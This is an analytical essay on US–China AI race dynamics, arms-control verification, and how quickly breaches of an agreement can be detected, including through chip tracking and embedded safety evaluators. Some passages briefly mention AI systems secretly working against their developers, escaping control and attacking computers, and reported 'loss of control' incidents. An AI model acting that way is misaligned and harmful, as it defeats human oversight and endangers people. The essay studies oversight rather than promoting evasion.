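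Experts disagree about whether slowing the race would reduce these dangers. In the collection that includes Fearon's paper, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is a long, ambiguous one before AGI in which states misjudge each other. A faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and states to neglect safety and security. A slower race would be safer on both accounts if each side could see what the other was doing, but a secret slowdown would prolong the period that worries Kreps.

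Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States prepare to survive the race no matter who leads it, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. This would reduce what a state loses by falling behind. If B stood to lose only 2 in the sabotage example, attacking a center under 30% suspicion would save it just 0.42. But B's threat to stop a real bid would also be weaker.

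### Do democracies keep promises that their rivals break?

The Biological Weapons Convention is the standard warning for democracies that sign agreements with closed states. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Moscow did not admit that the program had existed until 1992, under President Yeltsin.

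An American program of that size would have been much harder to keep secret for two decades, because Congress, the press or its own employees might have exposed it. A democracy may therefore be restrained by a treaty that its rival ignores. But the Soviet program did not give Moscow a decisive advantage, because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The treaty has lasted for half a century partly because cheating did not change the balance of power. An AI agreement might not survive similar cheating if Aschenbrenner is right about how much the winner would gain.

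Secrecy can also hurt the closed state. In the two-country RAND example with a cost of 30, each country wants to hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose open reporting makes China 80% sure of American restraint, but the United States is only 50% sure of China's. The United States accelerates, and China, expecting this, does too. Each gets 30 instead of the 60 it would get from joint restraint, so China would have reason to let inspectors in. With a cost of 10, however, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and China would get 70 by accelerating in secret instead of 60 from joint restraint. China's willingness to accept inspection could therefore be evidence of which game it thinks it is playing.

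A closed state also has reason to distrust a democracy, because the democracy's next government may abandon the deal. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A formal treaty is hard to get because it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president can drop a less formal agreement much more easily. China might therefore worry less that the United States would cheat secretly than that it would withdraw openly after China had given up its own progress.

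AI is harder to inspect than most weapons. In the same collection as Fearon, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that nuclear facilities are few and easy to recognize, whereas the same AI system may have both military and civilian uses. Inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. Such an agreement could reduce misunderstandings between armed forces but would not limit how capable their AI became.

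Other proposals would limit development itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. Verification is central to their plan because they assume the parties do not trust each other. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries, so that the path to superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

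### A coalition of democracies

Some people would rather have democracies agree among themselves first. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei describes how a coalition of democracies could use "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Export controls on advanced chips would help the coalition stay ahead.

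The coalition could lead to a wider agreement. Fewer governments would have to negotiate, its members could settle on safety standards, and China might prefer joining to falling further behind. But if one state can undo everyone else's restraint, the coalition would gain little safety by slowing down while China kept going. It would have to either use its lead to bring China in or race.

Export controls encourage a country to join an agreement only if joining ends them. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions applied to countries outside the treaty, which could escape them by signing. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American controls are meant to preserve the United States' technological lead. If China expects to face them whatever it does about safety, they give it no reason to accept limits.

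Export controls give China a reason to make its own chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump acknowledged this in November, when he said that if America did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves." According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could still buy under licence because China was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If so, the controls could slow China's progress now but become a weaker source of leverage later.

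The coalition might also provoke a race that China was not running. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that Americans have misunderstood China's priorities in AI. If China mainly wants useful applications, it has less reason to rush to build superintelligence than Aschenbrenner assumes, but a hostile coalition that openly seeks military superiority over it would give it more reason to start. However, China's government has an interest in making its aims look modest, so its statements alone cannot establish what its priorities are.

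### The US–China dialogue

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September. During the visit, they agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI.

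On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

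The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has said how it would check that the other was complying.

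The promise is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also easier to keep than a limit on development, since a state can build AI as powerful as it likes and still have an officer approve the AI's decisions.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ notes that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would take place. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A leader who believes that has a strong reason to break any limit on development. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in the article, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead.

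By the end of November, neither government had publicly accepted a limit on how it trains or builds AI, so the talks had not yet shown whether either would keep one. The incident channel could still help prevent retaliation. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, that country might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick, believable explanation could keep it from retaliating. In the sabotage example, if such contacts lowered B's suspicion of a harmless data center from 30% to 10%, an attack would be worthwhile for B only if it cost less than 0.7, rather than less than 2.1. The channel can have this effect only if each side believes what the other tells it.

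## How quickly must cheating be detected?

An agreement can fail even if every breach eventually comes to light, because a cheat keeps its gains until the others respond. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which a player gets 5 for cheating alone, 3 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection. If the other player responds k rounds after the first breach, the cheat collects 5 in each of those k rounds before its payoff falls to 1. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

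$$\delta^k\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}=0.5.$$

Players with a discount factor δ of 0.9 can keep an agreement if the response to cheating comes within six rounds. At 0.8, it has to come within three. If the race is so likely to end soon that δ falls to 0.54, as in the earlier example, the response has to come in the next round.

A low chance of detection works much like a long delay, because it makes the average wait longer. With δ at 0.9, players need at least a one in nine chance of discovering a breach in each round, which means an average wait of at most nine rounds. If a cheater could win the race before anyone noticed, as in Aschenbrenner's secret sprint, even certain detection would come too late.

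### The longest lag an agreement can survive

Fudenberg and Koh use a second version of their model to calculate how long a breach can stay hidden. Two firms either race at full speed or pace themselves at speed g, but a firm's new capabilities now stay secret until it releases them after a fixed lag, L. If one firm secretly races, its rival keeps pacing until the release reveals the breach, and then races too. By then the cheat is (1 − g)L ahead, and it keeps this lead because both firms are racing.

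The detection lag matters only at intermediate levels of risk. Below the lower cutoff given earlier, firms prefer a joint race no matter how well they can monitor each other. Above the upper cutoff, a firm with a careful rival is better off pacing itself too, even if the rival would never notice cheating. Between the cutoffs, joint pacing can last only if the lag is below a maximum.

Suppose the risk above the safety threshold is a constant λ and the discount rate is r. Counting from the moment its choice begins to affect its profits, a firm that cheats expects

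$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds.$$

The first part is what the cheater earns while its rival still paces, and the second is what it earns once its rival races. Joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and cheating is worth the same at the maximum lag. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3. The figures are new calculations, not results from the paper.

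| Constant risk | Change in payoff if rivals see the breach at once | Change if they never see it | Maximum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | −4% | +19% | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | −7% | +14% | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | −11% | +9% | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | −14% | +4% | 0.61 |
| **1.0** | −17% | 0% | No limit |

Rivals must detect a breach faster when the risk is lower, because a hidden breach is then more profitable. The cheater is more likely to survive to enjoy its lead, and discovery hurts it less because the open race that follows is less dangerous. At a risk of 0.6, rivals have to notice a breach about seven times as quickly as at a risk of 0.9.

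The units of time are not years, since a discount rate of 3 makes profits one unit away worth only about 5% as much as profits now, and few companies care that little about next year. A regulator cannot use the table to work out how many weeks it has to detect cheating. The results do suggest that monitoring has to be fastest when firms consider the danger moderate, which may be when they are least inclined to pay for it.

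In this version of the model, developers gain nothing from hidden capabilities until they release them. Real developers use unreleased models to speed up their own research, so a developer that cheats could build a larger lead in the same time, and the longest detection lag that still deters cheating would be shorter. Fast detection also does not guarantee restraint, because all developers racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

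Greater danger does not always make restraint easier. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, considers systems that stay dangerous after a firm stops developing them. If the risk is high but no longer rising, firms race for longer because they have less of a future to protect.

### What monitoring can reveal, and how soon

A law can require developers to report large training runs before they begin, and data-center owners to report their plans. Regulators would get this information early, since a large data center takes a year or more to build, and satellite images can confirm that one exists without its owner's help. But the same chips can train a new model, serve customers or test safeguards, and a developer can switch between these tasks quickly. Regulators can therefore use reports of computing power to estimate the fastest a developer could advance, but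 not how fast it is advancing.

Chip tracking extends this to the hardware's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification. That could reveal a missing shipment soon after it left its declared site, but not what anyone did with the chips.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI chips are used. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare a sample of these snapshots with the developer's records. The more chips they examined, the sooner they would be likely to detect cheating. Suppose a secret training run used 1,000 of a country's million chips and inspectors checked 500 at random each month. They would have a 39% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 in the first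 month and a 92% chance within five months. Doubling the number of checks would roughly halve the wait. The scheme needs a complete register of chips, and rival states would have to trust the hardware.

Auditors can check whether a company did the work a rule requires by examining its safety plans, test results and internal records. If they came once a year and missed nothing, a breach at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average. A test before each release is quicker but narrower. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it, and cautioned that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

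A thorough review takes much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 had posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review was published on November 5, nearly four months after July 15. Most of that time went to the wider assessment, which METR's staff worked on from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic had shared the evidence, so this was not a case of cheating, but a regulator with the same access might need as long to establish a breach. By Amodei's estimate, four months could be as long as the typical lead among American developers.

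Employees may know about a breach on the day it happens. Suppose 50 of them know, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it in a given month is then 64%. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 0.5%, the monthly chance would fall to 22%, and the average wait would rise from about a month and a half to four and a half months.

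Employees may have good reason to fear speaking up. OpenAI fired three employees in the fall of 2026 for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whistleblower protections like California's could therefore help regulators detect cheating sooner. Still, an employee may see only one part of a project, and a regulator cannot count on anyone speaking up.

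### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could find a breach within days, without waiting for a release or a scheduled audit. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. They argue that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress to such evaluators, because a shorter lag before detection makes pacing sustainable in more situations.

In his essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Business Standard reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators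 would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

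Other evaluators have weaker rights at Anthropic. Those in the lowest of its three access tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend on the company financially. But Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. Like a credit-rating agency, Accenture could lose a valuable client by being strict.

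OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| **METR** | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
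| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| **Goodfire** | Training runs, through the inner workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research can publicly explain some of these limits, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal. But OpenAI can withhold information and choose which employees Apollo speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

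Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, and the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This last gap matters most for an agreement between developers, because a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments.

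More access would not solve every problem. Two METR employees and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. It is also hard to predict from tests how a model will behave in other settings, as Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

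A voluntary arrangement also lets the company being examined negotiate what the examiners see. Courts can compel evidence, though usually long after the event. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A statute could let inspectors compel evidence before anything went wrong, and could also cover developers that made no pledge in September.

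### Openness about progress and about compliance

Monitoring can also do harm if it shows developers who is ahead, just as information about skill did harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of disaster.

Both can happen in a variation on the earlier speed example, where going faster helps a developer win but adds to the risk of disaster. Suppose two developers have an even chance of being equally skilled. Otherwise, one of them, which could be either, makes nine times as much progress as the other at any given speed.

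| What the developers know | Their speeds | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about anyone's skill** | 0.25 each | 25% |
| **They are equally skilled** | 0.33 each | 33% |
| **One is far more skilled** | Leader 0.18, follower 0.44 | 23% |

Both developers become less careful when they learn that the race is close. If they learn that one is far ahead, the follower becomes more reckless, but the overall risk falls because the leader slows down and usually wins. If the developers always knew each other's skill, the average risk would be 28%, slightly higher than if they never knew it.

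News about the technology can also affect whether states race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, being certain that superintelligence is possible encourages states to race. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side knows whether racing could succeed.

This tension is easier to manage if monitors treat progress and compliance separately. Progress means how capable a developer's systems are and how fast they are improving. Compliance means whether the developer has done the required tests or stayed within an agreed limit. Monitors may have to measure progress to check a limit on it, but they can choose to report only whether the developer is within that limit. In the speed example, a report that both developers were at or below 0.1 would not show either of them which was more skilled.

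METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal. A public authority with access to the same evidence could check that judgment without passing the details to competitors.

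Developers have recently published more about their progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's AI agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI wants the law to require all developers to report such indicators. It has also published a measure of how well its base models predict text, and suggested using it to help pace frontier AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. These figures could help enforce a speed limit if there were one. Without one, they may do more to inform rivals about the state of the race than to reassure them. Progress is also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

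### When computing power becomes a poor guide

Computing power is easier to monitor than software, but developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, far below the 10²⁶ threshold in laws such as California's.

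A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to watch more and more developers, including some with small budgets. Training thresholds also miss improvements made after training, such as letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

Despite these changes, monitoring computing power can still help to enforce a limit on how fast the frontier advances. The leading developers combine the newest methods with the most hardware, so their largest training runs should remain visible. Monitoring works less well for preventing anyone from gaining a fixed dangerous capability, such as help with making a biological weapon. Prevention would be even harder if an inspector leaked an efficient training method, so developers have a legitimate reason to insist on some secrecy.

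Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make cheating harder to detect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. Training a leading open-weight model still takes a large data center, so regulators can detect the project before the model is released. After that, they cannot see everyone who runs or modifies it, and much of this activity takes too little computing power to attract attention.

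A four-month gap would also limit what a slowdown among closed developers could achieve. If they halved their pace while open-weight developers kept to theirs, the open models would catch up in about eight months. It could take longer, because some open-weight developers learn from the answers of closed models and so might slow down too, and because the gap in practical use may be larger than estimated. But an agreement that left out open-weight developers would probably not hold back the most capable systems for long.

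A review as long as METR's would work for an open-weight model only if the developer had to wait for the result before releasing it, because nobody can recall such a model after release.
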